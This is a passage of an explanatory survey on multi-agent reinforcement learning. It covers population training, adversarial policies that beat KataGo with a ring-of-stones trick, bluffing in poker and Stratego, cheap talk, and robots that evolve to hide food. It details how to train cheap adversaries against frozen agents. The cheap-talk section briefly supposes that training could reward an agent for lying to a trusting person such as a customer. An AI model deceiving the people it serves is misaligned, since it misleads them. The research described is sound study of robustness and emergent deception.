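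Policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, turn this lesson into an algorithm:

1. Play every pair of agents in the population and record the results in a table.
2. Compute the equilibrium of that table, which is a mixture of the agents.
3. Train a new agent to beat the mixture.
4. Add it to the population and return to step 1.

If the process starts from A in the example above, the first new agent is C. C beats A, so the equilibrium of the two is C alone, and the next new agent is B. With all three in the table, the equilibrium is the 7/15, 1/15, 7/15 mixture. None of the three beats this mixture, so the process stops, whereas self-play would have gone back to A. With neural networks, step 3 is only approximate, so the guarantee is weaker.

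Balduzzi and colleagues compared three versions of PSRO with self-play on two games full of cycles. One was Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide ten coins among three areas and the player who wins more areas wins the game. All three versions did much better than self-play, but this compared a population of PSRO agents with the single final agent from self-play. When the researchers kept every agent that self-play had produced, that population still did worst in the other game but slightly beat two of the three PSRO versions in Blotto. Much of the benefit in Blotto therefore seems to come from keeping old agents, whatever rule produces the new ones.

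### AlphaStar's league

The best-known population of this kind is the one DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, which it presented in 2019. AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings, without a full view of what the other is doing. Each player commands one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues gave AlphaStar a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*).

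An agent that starts from random play has almost no chance of discovering a complete strategy, because it would have to take thousands of correct actions in a row before, say, an air force became useful. The researchers therefore first trained the networks to imitate 971,000 recorded human games. During reinforcement learning, they penalised departures from the imitation policy and sometimes rewarded agents for following a human player's order of construction.

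The league consisted of twelve learning agents of three types, plus frozen copies of them saved along the way.

- **Main agents**, one per race, were the players the researchers actually wanted. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% against all the saved players. The other 15% went to older main agents that they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
- **Main exploiters**, also one per race, trained only to beat the main agents. When one beat all three in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league saved a copy and reset the exploiter to its human-imitating starting point.
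- **League exploiters**, two per race, looked for strategies that beat every saved player. After each save, they had a 25% chance of a reset.

Exploiters could learn narrow tricks that were easy to counter. This did no harm, since their purpose was to expose weaknesses that the main agents would then have to fix. Resetting each exploiter led it to learn a new trick instead of refining the last one.

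A league of hundreds of players also needs a rule for choosing opponents. The equal chances of fictitious self-play would waste many games on players the agent always beats. In AlphaStar's league, agent $A$ met opponent $B$ with probability

$$\frac{f(P[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_C f(P[A\text{ beats }C])},$$

where $f$ was usually $(1-x)^p$, which favours the hardest opponents. Exploiters and struggling main agents could use $x(1-x)$, which favours close matches. For an agent with four possible opponents, and with $p=2$, the rules work out as follows.

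| Agent's win rate against the opponent | Equal chance | Hardest first | Closest match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% | 25% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 25% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 25% | 71% | 32% |

PSRO would choose the opponents from the equilibrium of the whole payoff table. AlphaStar's rule is cruder but serves a similar purpose. An agent that maximises its average win rate can ignore one rare strategy that always beats it. Under AlphaStar's rule, the more an agent loses to a strategy, the more often it faces that strategy.

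The researchers tested the system's components in shorter runs, with one map and Protoss on both sides. They measured strength on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Main agents reached 1,540 without exploiters. Adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and then adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. On a separate measure of how hard the whole league was to exploit, the league scored 6% without exploiters, 35% with main exploiters, and 62% with both kinds.

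Self-play alone reached a surprisingly high Elo rating of 1,519, compared with 1,143 for equal-chance fictitious play. But it also led to more forgetting. Its win rate against its most difficult past version averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the methods that used past opponents. Elo mostly measures the skill part of the game and reveals little about cycles, so researchers who judged training by Elo alone would have had little reason to give up self-play.

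The league was also not the biggest ingredient. An agent trained without any human data scored only 149.

After 44 days the league had produced almost 900 players. The researchers entered the three main agents in StarCraft II's official online rankings under anonymous accounts. The agents placed above 99.8% of ranked human players and reached Grandmaster, the top division, with all three races. A version of AlphaStar trained only by imitation had placed above 84%. Vinyals and colleagues note that these matches did not directly measure how well AlphaStar would perform against someone who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

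### Training against a frozen opponent

A main exploiter chases a target that keeps learning. The task is much easier if the target, or victim, never changes. Suppose the attacker is player $\alpha$ and the victim, player $\nu$, follows a fixed policy $\pi_\nu$. The next state and the attacker's reward normally depend on both players' actions, but now the victim's action comes from a fixed rule:

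$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\quad R'_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,s')=R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu,s'),\quad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s).$$

The victim is now part of the environment, so the attacker faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem whose solution is a best response. The attacker needs only to play against the victim, without seeing its weights. The attacker's results also put a lower limit on the victim's exploitability, since a perfect best response would do at least as well.

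In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) used this method on the simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues had published. Their adversaries received a reward only at the end of a match and trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many as their victims. In You Shall Not Pass, where a blocker has to stop a runner, the normal blocker won 47% of the time and the adversary won 86%. The adversary never stood up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner often fell over without being touched.

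To find out why, the researchers masked the runner's view so that the runner always saw the blocker in a typical starting position, whatever the blocker was doing.

| Blocker | Wins against normal runner | Wins against masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The adversary won by taking a body position to which the runner's network responded badly. Seeing the adversary therefore hurt the runner, even though the runner needed to see a normal blocker coming.

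The attack did not always work so well. In sumo, a wrestler that falls loses at once, so the adversary could not lie down. It knelt in the middle of the ring instead, and beat one victim 88% of the time but did worse than normal opponents against two others. The attack also worked much less well against four-legged ants than against humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the humanoid having more joints for the adversary to manipulate.

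Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate in You Shall Not Pass from 87% to about 10%. The runner then became worse at playing against a normal blocker, unless the researchers mixed normal blockers into the training. New adversaries beat the retrained runners at least as often as before, but they had to physically trip the runners because the earlier kind of attack no longer worked.

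### KataGo and the ring of stones

The humanoids were not very good wrestlers or runners, so their flaws could have reflected a lack of skill. The Go program KataGo was a stricter test. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo learned mainly through self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead from the current position. More search, measured in "visits" per move, makes KataGo stronger, and with 4,096 visits it is already well beyond the best humans.

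Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, froze KataGo's weights and trained adversaries against it. The adversaries searched ahead, using KataGo's network to predict its replies. An adversary with random starting weights would lose almost every game to the full-strength program, so each one first played early versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever it won often enough.

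The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo used, a few stray enemy stones can stop a player from scoring the territory around them. Human players would normally agree that such stones are dead and remove them, so this adversary was partly exploiting the scoring rules. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing before the outcome was settled, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

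They then repeated the attack on the patched program, and the second adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's play. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary builds a small group of stones, KataGo surrounds it with a ring of stones, and the adversary then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to rescue the ring but does not take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until about one move before it loses the ring, and this loss decides the game.

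| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

These results are for the unpatched program, so the attack did not depend on the patch. Search helps, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

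With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the adversary averages about 0.95 per game against KataGo at 4,096 visits. By this measure, KataGo, one of the strongest Go players ever built, is almost as exploitable as someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle.

The adversary had never played any other Go program, but it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then used its method without a computer's help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the method against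 several more programs.

### Three defences

From December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the trick was already under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits, using a variation of the same trick.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two defences of their own. In one, an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging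 whether a group is safe that fails for large rings. With enough search, the transformer played at the level of top human players.

| Defence | Adversary | Defender's search | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | New "gift" trick | 512 visits | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Final adversary of the series | 65,536 visits | 42% |
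| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Separately trained | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Adapted ring trick | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All but one of these adversaries used some form of the ring. The exception led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, then used the rule against repeating a board position to stop KataGo from recapturing. Training this adversary took 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

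Each defence worked against previously encountered attacks. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier adversaries, but the separately trained adversary beat it at 512 visits, using less than 5% as much training compute as KataGo. To a human, the new rings look much like the old ones and are no harder to defend against. KataGo had apparently learned to recognise particular rings without learning that rings in general can be captured.

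The defences did help, since an adversary that wins 4% of games at 4,096 visits is far less dangerous than one that wins 97%. A reader commenting on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' online summary, suggested that some of the newer attacks delay the collapse until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect. This fits the gift trick and the separately trained adversary, which both get much weaker when KataGo searches more, but not the larger ring, which still won most games at 65,536 visits.

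The transformer also lost, so convolution is probably not the main cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an opponent with the same strength and blind spots never tests whether a ring is safe. But they cannot rule out a more general problem with neural networks, since every program they tested learned through self-play. They suggest PSRO as a possible remedy but did not try it.

The nine rounds of adversarial training were in some ways a very small league, with one main agent and one exploiter. AlphaStar's league kept resetting its exploiters, but here each adversary continued from the last, and all nine produced rings of stones. This lack of variety may be why a separately trained adversary could still beat the main agent using so little computing power. Adding variety would take a lot of computing power, since finding the attacks already took 18 times as much as learning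 to defend against them.

### Where the problem stands in 2026

Researchers have since made some progress. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers, and tests it in 720 games against the ring adversary, each starting from a position that already contains a ring. Tseng and colleagues say that a hybrid like this is more robust than a convolutional network of similar size but still vulnerable. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that looks for situations in which a policy fails without training an adversary. Such searches could reduce the computation needed to find flaws, if they find as wide a range as trained adversaries do.

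In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a handicap match. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, Shin began each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game badly. He won the second by 4.5 points, using an opening that kept the board small and then protecting his lead. He won the third by 11.5 points, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). So the best human player, playing normally, still needs a substantial head start.

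In August, Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said in a livestream that humans can now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report, he explained that a player can make messy moves, lead the program along and slowly wear it down, and can win this way even after giving it nine handicap stones. This sounds like the ring trick. Ke cited no match and named no version of the program, so his remark is weaker evidence than the 2024 win rates, but it does suggest that top players do not regard the problem as solved.

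### What the losses say about skill

A sceptic could reply that these games have little to do with being good at Go. Many professionals and amateurs played and studied with KataGo in the three years between its release and the research, yet nobody seems to have used the ring trick. A program that loses only to bizarre play is still the better player by any normal standard, and the fact that Shin needed two extra stones supports that view.

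The sceptic is right about KataGo's rank, but strangeness alone doesn't explain the losses, because the trained adversaries found something more specific. Gleave and colleagues also tested their humanoids against opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1% of matches in sumo and You Shall Not Pass. They won as many as 30% to 50% in the penalty shoot-out, so the sceptic has a better case there. Wang and colleagues wrote several simple, odd strategies by hand, and none worked well against the patched KataGo.

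The weakness found in Go also involves a basic skill of the ordinary game, judging whether a surrounded group will survive. KataGo usually does this extremely well but seems to rely on a method that fails when the group forms a ring. A beginner can quickly learn to protect such a group. Wang and colleagues compared two positions that differed only by the stone that closed the ring. The network's internal activity was similar until its 26th layer, where a few channels diverged sharply. Training on ring positions changed the same channels.

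The result is harder to fit with the spinning top model, which implies that results between strong players depend mostly on skill. One possible explanation is that KataGo is further from the tip than its record against humans suggests. Players at the tip are close to equilibrium, and a player that loses 97% of its games to a single opponent is far from equilibrium.

Using the word "ordinary" also assumes that opponents will keep playing as they always have. In a zero-sum game, an opponent gains by steering play towards whatever its rival handles worst, and training against a frozen copy of that rival will push it to do so. This matters little to someone who uses KataGo to review their own games. But when opponents can practise in advance and have something to gain, a high average win rate offers no protection against one that has found a flaw.

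## Bluffing in poker and Stratego

Both players in Go can see the whole board, but poker players hold cards that their opponents cannot see. A poker player who never bets a bad hand as if it were a good one reveals too much about their cards. An agent trained on a zero-sum reward can therefore learn to bluff without anyone asking it to deceive. Better training might remove KataGo's trouble with rings of stones, but it only brings an agent closer to bluffing at the right rate.

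### Poker with three cards

In 1950 Harold Kuhn published a version of poker small enough to solve by hand. The deck has a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put 1 chip into the pot (the ante) and take one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player 1 either checks, adding no chips, or bets 1 more chip. A player facing a bet can fold and lose the ante, or call by adding 1 chip, after which the higher card wins. If player 1 checks, player 2 can also check, and the higher card wins the antes. Player 2 can instead bet, and player 1 then folds or calls.

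Suppose a player with the queen faces a bet. Folding loses 1 chip. Calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king, so compared with folding it gains 3 chips or costs 1. The bettor is equally likely to have either card. If the bettor bets the jack with probability $b_J$ and the king with probability $b_K$, calling and folding are equally good when

$$3\,b_J = b_K.$$

The bettor should bluff with the jack one third as often as it bets with the king. If it bluffs more often, an opponent holding the queen should always call, and the bluffs lose money. If it bluffs less often, that opponent should always fold, and a bet with the king then wins only the ante.

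A similar calculation shows how often player 2 should call. If player 1 gives up with the jack, player 1 loses 1 chip, while a bluff wins 1 if player 2 folds and loses 2 if player 2 calls. The two options are equally good when player 2 calls two thirds of the time. When player 1 opens with a bluff, player 2 has the king half the time and always calls with it, so player 2 needs to call with the queen only one third of the time.

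The table gives one equilibrium of the whole game.

| Card | Player 1 | Player 2 after a check | Player 2 facing a bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | Bets | Bets | Calls |
| Queen | Checks, then calls a bet 2/3 of the time | Checks | Calls 1/3 of the time |
| Jack | Bets 1/3 of the time, otherwise checks and folds to a bet | Bets 1/3 of the time | Folds |

There are six equally likely deals. Taking them in the order jack–queen, jack–king, queen–jack, queen–king, king–jack and king–queen, with player 1's card first, player 1's average result is

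$$\frac16\left(-\frac23-\frac43+1-\frac53+1+\frac43\right)=-\frac1{18}.$$

Player 1 loses a little on average because player 2 sees player 1's first move before choosing.

Player 1 has other equilibrium policies, including one that never opens with a bet and so never bluffs, but player 2's only equilibrium policy is the one in the table. If player 2 never bluffed but otherwise played as well as possible, an opponent who knew this could safely fold the queen to every bet. Player 2 would then lose 1/18 of a chip per hand instead of winning 1/18.

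### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Real poker is far too large to solve this way. Most strong poker programs are based on counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007) introduced in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*. CFR is a form of self-play that keeps a running total, called regret, for every action at every decision point.

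1. Start with all regrets at zero and a policy that chooses at random.
2. Pick one player to update, and play a hand using both players' current policies.
3. At each of that player's decisions, work out what every available action would have earned, and the average for the current mixture of actions.
4. Add the difference between each action's result and that average to the action's regret.
5. From then on, choose actions in proportion to their positive regrets, or at random if there are none.
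6. Switch players and repeat, keeping an average of all the policies used along the way.

If $u_t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$ and $\bar u_t$ is the average for the current mixture, steps 4 and 5 are

$$R_T(a)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\bigl(u_t(a)-\bar u_t\bigr),\qquad p_{T+1}(a)=\frac{\max(R_T(a),0)}{\sum_b \max(R_T(b),0)}.$$

The regret is called counterfactual because the weight $w_t$ is the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead to this decision if the player were trying to reach it.

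Suppose a player in Kuhn poker holds the queen and faces a bet. At first the opponent bets jacks and kings equally often, so calling averages 0, folding averages −1, and choosing between them at random averages −0.5. Before weighting, the regret for calling rises by 0.5 and the regret for folding falls by 0.5, so next time the player always calls. Bluffing with the jack then loses money, and the regret for bluffing falls. Once bluffs become rare, most bets come from kings, and folding becomes the better choice. The current policies can keep cycling like this, as in rock-paper-scissors, but in a two-player zero-sum game their averages approach an equilibrium. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that keeping regret low at each decision separately is enough to keep it low for the whole game. The algorithm contains no reference to bluffing or to the opponent's beliefs, and it arrives at betting the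 jack by adding up regrets, as it does for every other action.

### Libratus and Pluribus

In January 2017, the program Libratus played four specialist professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Brown and Sandholm (2018), in *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, describe bluffing as "a necessary feature in any competitive-poker strategy". The game has about $10^{161}$ decision points, so they first ran CFR on a simplified version that grouped similar hands and bet sizes, which gave Libratus an overall plan. During play, Libratus calculated a more detailed strategy for the later part of each hand.

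That second calculation must also account for hands the player does not hold. A large bet with a weak hand works only if the player would also make it with strong ones, so solving the current situation in isolation can make the strategy much easier to exploit. Doing so in one smaller poker game raised exploitability from 41 to 397 thousandths of a big blind per hand. (The big blind is a compulsory bet at the start of a hand.) Libratus's method, which makes the new strategy fit the overall plan, reduced it to 10.

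The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands, and the four professionals split a $200,000 prize pool according to their results. Libratus beat each of them individually and won overall by an average of 0.147 big blinds per hand. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. In a question-and-answer session published by The Winnower (2017), its makers explained that it could bet from a tenth of the pot to 20 times the pot, and used extreme sizes where humans never had. It also changed its bet sizes between hands, so opponents had to keep adapting.

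We can't tell from the match how a fixed policy would have held up, because Libratus improved its strategy each night by computing responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used often and its plan had covered only roughly.

Pluribus, the successor, did play a fixed strategy, at tables of six. Brown and Sandholm (2019), in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, again used a form of CFR, although CFR doesn't guarantee an equilibrium with more than two players. Computing the overall plan took eight days on one server and would have cost about $144 in rented computing time. For each decision after the first round of betting, Pluribus worked out what it would do with every hand it could be holding, then acted on its real one.

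| Match | Hands | Pluribus's winnings (thousandths of a big blind per hand) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Pluribus, five professionals | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
| Five copies of Pluribus, one professional | 10,000 (5,000 for each of two players) | 32 | 15 |

These figures correct for some of the luck. They make it likely that Pluribus was the stronger player, but the margins are only about two standard errors, so its exact advantage is uncertain. Against one of the two professionals who faced five copies of it, the result was not statistically significant.

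Pluribus made "donk bets" far more often than professionals do. A donk bet means calling at the end of one betting round and then opening the next with a bet, which most players avoid as a weak move, as Carnegie Mellon University noted in announcing the result. Pluribus's play also matched conventional advice in places. Early in self-play, it tried entering hands by only matching the big blind, which experts discourage, but it gradually stopped doing so in most positions.

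### Bluffing with hidden pieces

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's flag. When a piece attacks another, both players see what the pieces are, and the weaker one leaves the board. The strongest piece, the 10, loses if the weak Spy attacks it. A Texas hold'em player can have 1,326 hands, while a Stratego player can arrange the pieces in more than $10^{33}$ ways. The methods used in poker, which track every hand an opponent might have, are impractical at this scale.

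DeepMind's DeepNash, which Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022) describe in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, learned from self-play alone and did not search ahead. To stop the policies from cycling, the researchers changed the reward during training. Player $i$, choosing action $a_i$ against an opponent $j$, received

$$r_i' = r_i-\eta\log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i)}+\eta\log\frac{\pi_j(a_j)}{\pi_j^{\mathrm{ref}}(a_j)}.$$

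The first logarithm penalises a player for choosing an action more often than a reference policy does. The second rewards the player when its opponent does so, which keeps the game zero-sum. Training modifies the reward, lets the policies settle, and then makes the settled policies the new reference.

Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and player 1 wins if the coins match. Both reference policies start at 99.9% heads, with $\eta=0.2$. The policies first settle at 90% heads for player 1 and 26% for player 2. Using these as the new reference policies and repeating the calculation gives about 47% and 39%, then 48% and 50%, close to the equilibrium of 50% each.

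In games against people, DeepNash bluffed by making weak pieces look strong and strong pieces look weak. In one game it chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, a weak piece worth 2, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent brought up the Spy to capture the supposed 10 and lost the Spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 as if it were a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. DeepNash also declined to capture a 6 with its hidden 9, probably because keeping the 9 secret was worth more. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" as a human observer naturally would. The training reward depended on winning and on the reference policy, and had no term for deception.

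DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website in April 2022 and placed third in its rankings. This was a weaker test than it sounds, because most strong players had left the site by then and the opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*). At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including most of those against the highest-ranked players it met.

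### The first superhuman Stratego player

Sokota and colleagues' program, Ataraxos, clearly surpassed the best human players at Stratego in 2025. Through self-play, one network learned to arrange the pieces and another learned to move them. The researchers began with a large reward for randomness and large updates to the policy, and reduced both as training went on. If they reduced the reward too quickly, the policy became predictable, stopped improving and was often easy to exploit.

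A third network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos used it to sample possible arrangements, played 1,000 continuations of up to 40 moves, and slightly adjusted its usual policy in favour of the moves that did best. The adjustment had to be small because when the researchers let the search ignore the usual policy, Ataraxos played much worse than it did with no search at all. It was relying on quirks of its own play that other opponents did not share.

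| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 5.5 billion | 163 million |
| Estimated training cost at 2025 prices | $3 million to $4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| World championship demonstration | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

The main test of Ataraxos was a 20-game series against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion whom another veteran calls the best player ever. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt, had three weeks to look for weaknesses, and earned extra money for wins and draws. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. It used some bluffs less often than humans do, and others that humans consider far too risky. It left its flag without a full wall of bombs about a third of the time. When behind, it stalled and pestered its opponent in ways that some players considered rude.

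The series shows that Ataraxos plays better than people, but it does not rule out a weakness like KataGo's. Niemeijer had only 20 games to find one, whereas an adversarial program can train against a frozen opponent for as many games as its designers have the computing power to run.

### Do bluffing agents need special algorithms?

Ataraxos succeeded with a fairly standard policy-gradient method, although researchers had assumed for years that ordinary self-play would fail in games with hidden information and had built methods on CFR or fictitious play instead. Its success is consistent with Rudolph and colleagues' finding that properly tuned policy-gradient methods do at least as well as those alternatives on five smaller games. In their comparison, DeepNash's algorithm matched the policy-gradient methods in a few cases but usually did worse, and a neural-network version of CFR was uncompetitive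 in all five games.

This is not evidence against CFR itself, since Rudolph and colleagues used a version without neural networks to compute the near-equilibrium policies that served as a benchmark. They tested only one neural-network method based on CFR. Because they expected it to lose, they published the results of every setting they tried.

Bluffing does not seem to require an algorithm designed around it, only enough randomness to keep the policy unpredictable. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gives this some theoretical support. It proves that self-play with a policy-gradient method gets close to an equilibrium of a slightly modified game at some point in training, though not necessarily at the end. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and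 Schmid, 2026) reports that plain self-play, rewarded only for winning, produced a superhuman player of a strategy game with hidden information after seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

### Why a bet can mislead and a promise cannot

A bet with the jack puts a chip at risk and misleads because the same player makes the same bet with the king, but it is not a false statement. In the equilibrium above, player 1 opens with a bet three times as often with the king as with the jack. If player 2 has the queen, an opening bet raises the chance that player 1 has the king from one half to three quarters. Player 1 would lose money by betting as often with the jack as with the king, so the bet still carries some information.

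Suppose player 1 can also announce a card before the betting, at no cost and with no penalty for lying. If announcing "king" made player 2 fold a queen more often, player 1 would announce "king" whenever they held a jack, and if announcing "jack" made player 2 call with a queen more often, player 1 would announce "jack" whenever they held a king. The only stable outcome is for player 2 to ignore the announcement.

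Economists call messages that have no direct effect on payoffs cheap talk. In any two-player zero-sum game, the listener can ignore every message and still get at least the value of the same game without messages. The speaker can also guarantee its own value by always sending the same message. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, neither can do better than this at equilibrium, so no message can contain information that the listener could use to improve its payoff.

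The result depends on interests being fully opposed. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that messages can be partly informative when the speaker's and listener's interests partly agree, and that they become vaguer as those interests diverge. Michael Noukhovitch and colleagues tested this with learning agents in *Emergent Communication under Competition* (2021). A sender saw a target on a circle and sent a message to a receiver, which then chose a point. Each agent wanted the point to be close to its own target, and the researchers varied the angle between the two targets. At 0 degrees the agents wanted the same thing, and at 180 degrees their interests were exactly opposed, because the distances along the circle from any point to two opposite points always add up to half the circumference.

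The agents communicated even when they were partly in competition, and more so when their interests overlapped more. In a separate negotiation game, communication emerged only if both agents benefited from it. Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication from manipulation, in which the sender influences the receiver to benefit itself at the receiver's expense.

Two reviews of the wider field reach similar conclusions. *Emergent Language* (2024) says that meaningful communication might emerge between cooperating agents but not in a fully competitive setting. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023) adds that competition between teams can improve the messages teammates send one another. This is consistent with the theory, since teammates share a reward even when their teams compete.

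The theory applies to players who have already learned how far to trust each other. A partly trained agent, or a person used to honest conversation, may believe a message that an equilibrium player would ignore. Training can then reward the sender for lying. Lying works only if the listener has some reason to believe the message, as when an ally in the board game Diplomacy relies on a promise or a customer needs to know what a product does.

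## Robots and simulated foragers competing for limited food

Foragers competing for limited food can reveal its location by standing next to it, much as poker players can reveal a strong hand by betting on it. In most of the experiments below, the competition is only partly zero-sum because the total amount of food the agents collect depends on how they treat one another.

### Robots that went dark near food

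Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, simulated robots in a square arena three metres wide. Food and poison lay near opposite corners. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving over the coloured paper underneath. In each trial of 1,200 time units, a robot gained a point for each unit spent near the food and lost one for each unit near the poison. Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see and which carried no penalty.

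Ten robots shared an arena, but only eight could fit around the food, and they sometimes pushed each other away. If all ten arrived and shared the space equally, each could feed at most 80% of the time.

The researchers trained the robots by evolutionary search rather than gradient learning. The 33 connection weights in a robot's controller stayed fixed throughout its life, so no robot learned from its own points. The researchers divided 1,000 robots into 100 groups, ranked all the robots after ten trials, and kept the best 200. They bred the next generation by mixing those robots' weights and changing some at random, then assigned the new robots to groups at random. They ran this process for 500 generations in each of 20 separate populations.

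At first the robots flashed at random. As they evolved to find the food and stay there, their flashes made that part of the arena brighter, and other robots evolved to drive towards blue light. To measure how much the light revealed, the researchers ranked the four quarters of a robot's view from brightest to dimmest and recorded how often the food was in each. If $p_q$ is the share of the time that it was in quarter $q$, the information is

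$$I = 1-\frac{H}{\log 4},\qquad H=-\sum_{q=1}^{4} p_q\log p_q.$$

$I$ is 0 if the food is equally likely to be in any quarter and 1 if it is always in the same one. It peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. $I$ would have that value if, for example, the food were in the brightest quarter 50% of the time, in each of the next two 20% of the time, and in the dimmest 10% of the time.

The scoring rule did not include light, but the light now attracted crowds, so selection began to favour robots that stayed dark while feeding. After generation 52, robots were less likely to emit light near the food than near the poison. In a comparison experiment where the robots had to keep flashing at random, the light continued to reveal the food.

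### Why the concealment was only partial

In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never emitted light near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues, who had expected selection to favour concealment, found it somewhat surprising that it stopped partway. They explain it by a feedback between sending light and following it:

1. When light reveals the food well, robots evolve to follow it, and a robot that lights up while feeding draws a crowd. Selection against doing so is strong.
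2. As robots go dark, the remaining light is a poorer guide, and robots evolve to follow it less.
3. A robot that still lights up then attracts few rivals and loses little. Eventually, random mutations restore the light about as fast as selection removes it.

The evidence for this is reasonable but not conclusive. Attraction to blue light did fall after generation 36, and selection against lighting up was stronger when attraction was stronger, but that correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in just 11 of the 20 populations. When the researchers made the mutation rate a hundred times lower from generation 250, robots emitted light near food 8% of the time instead of 12%, as the explanation predicts. The information from the light did not fall, because the robots also became better foragers and the larger crowd at the food still gave off enough light to be noticed.

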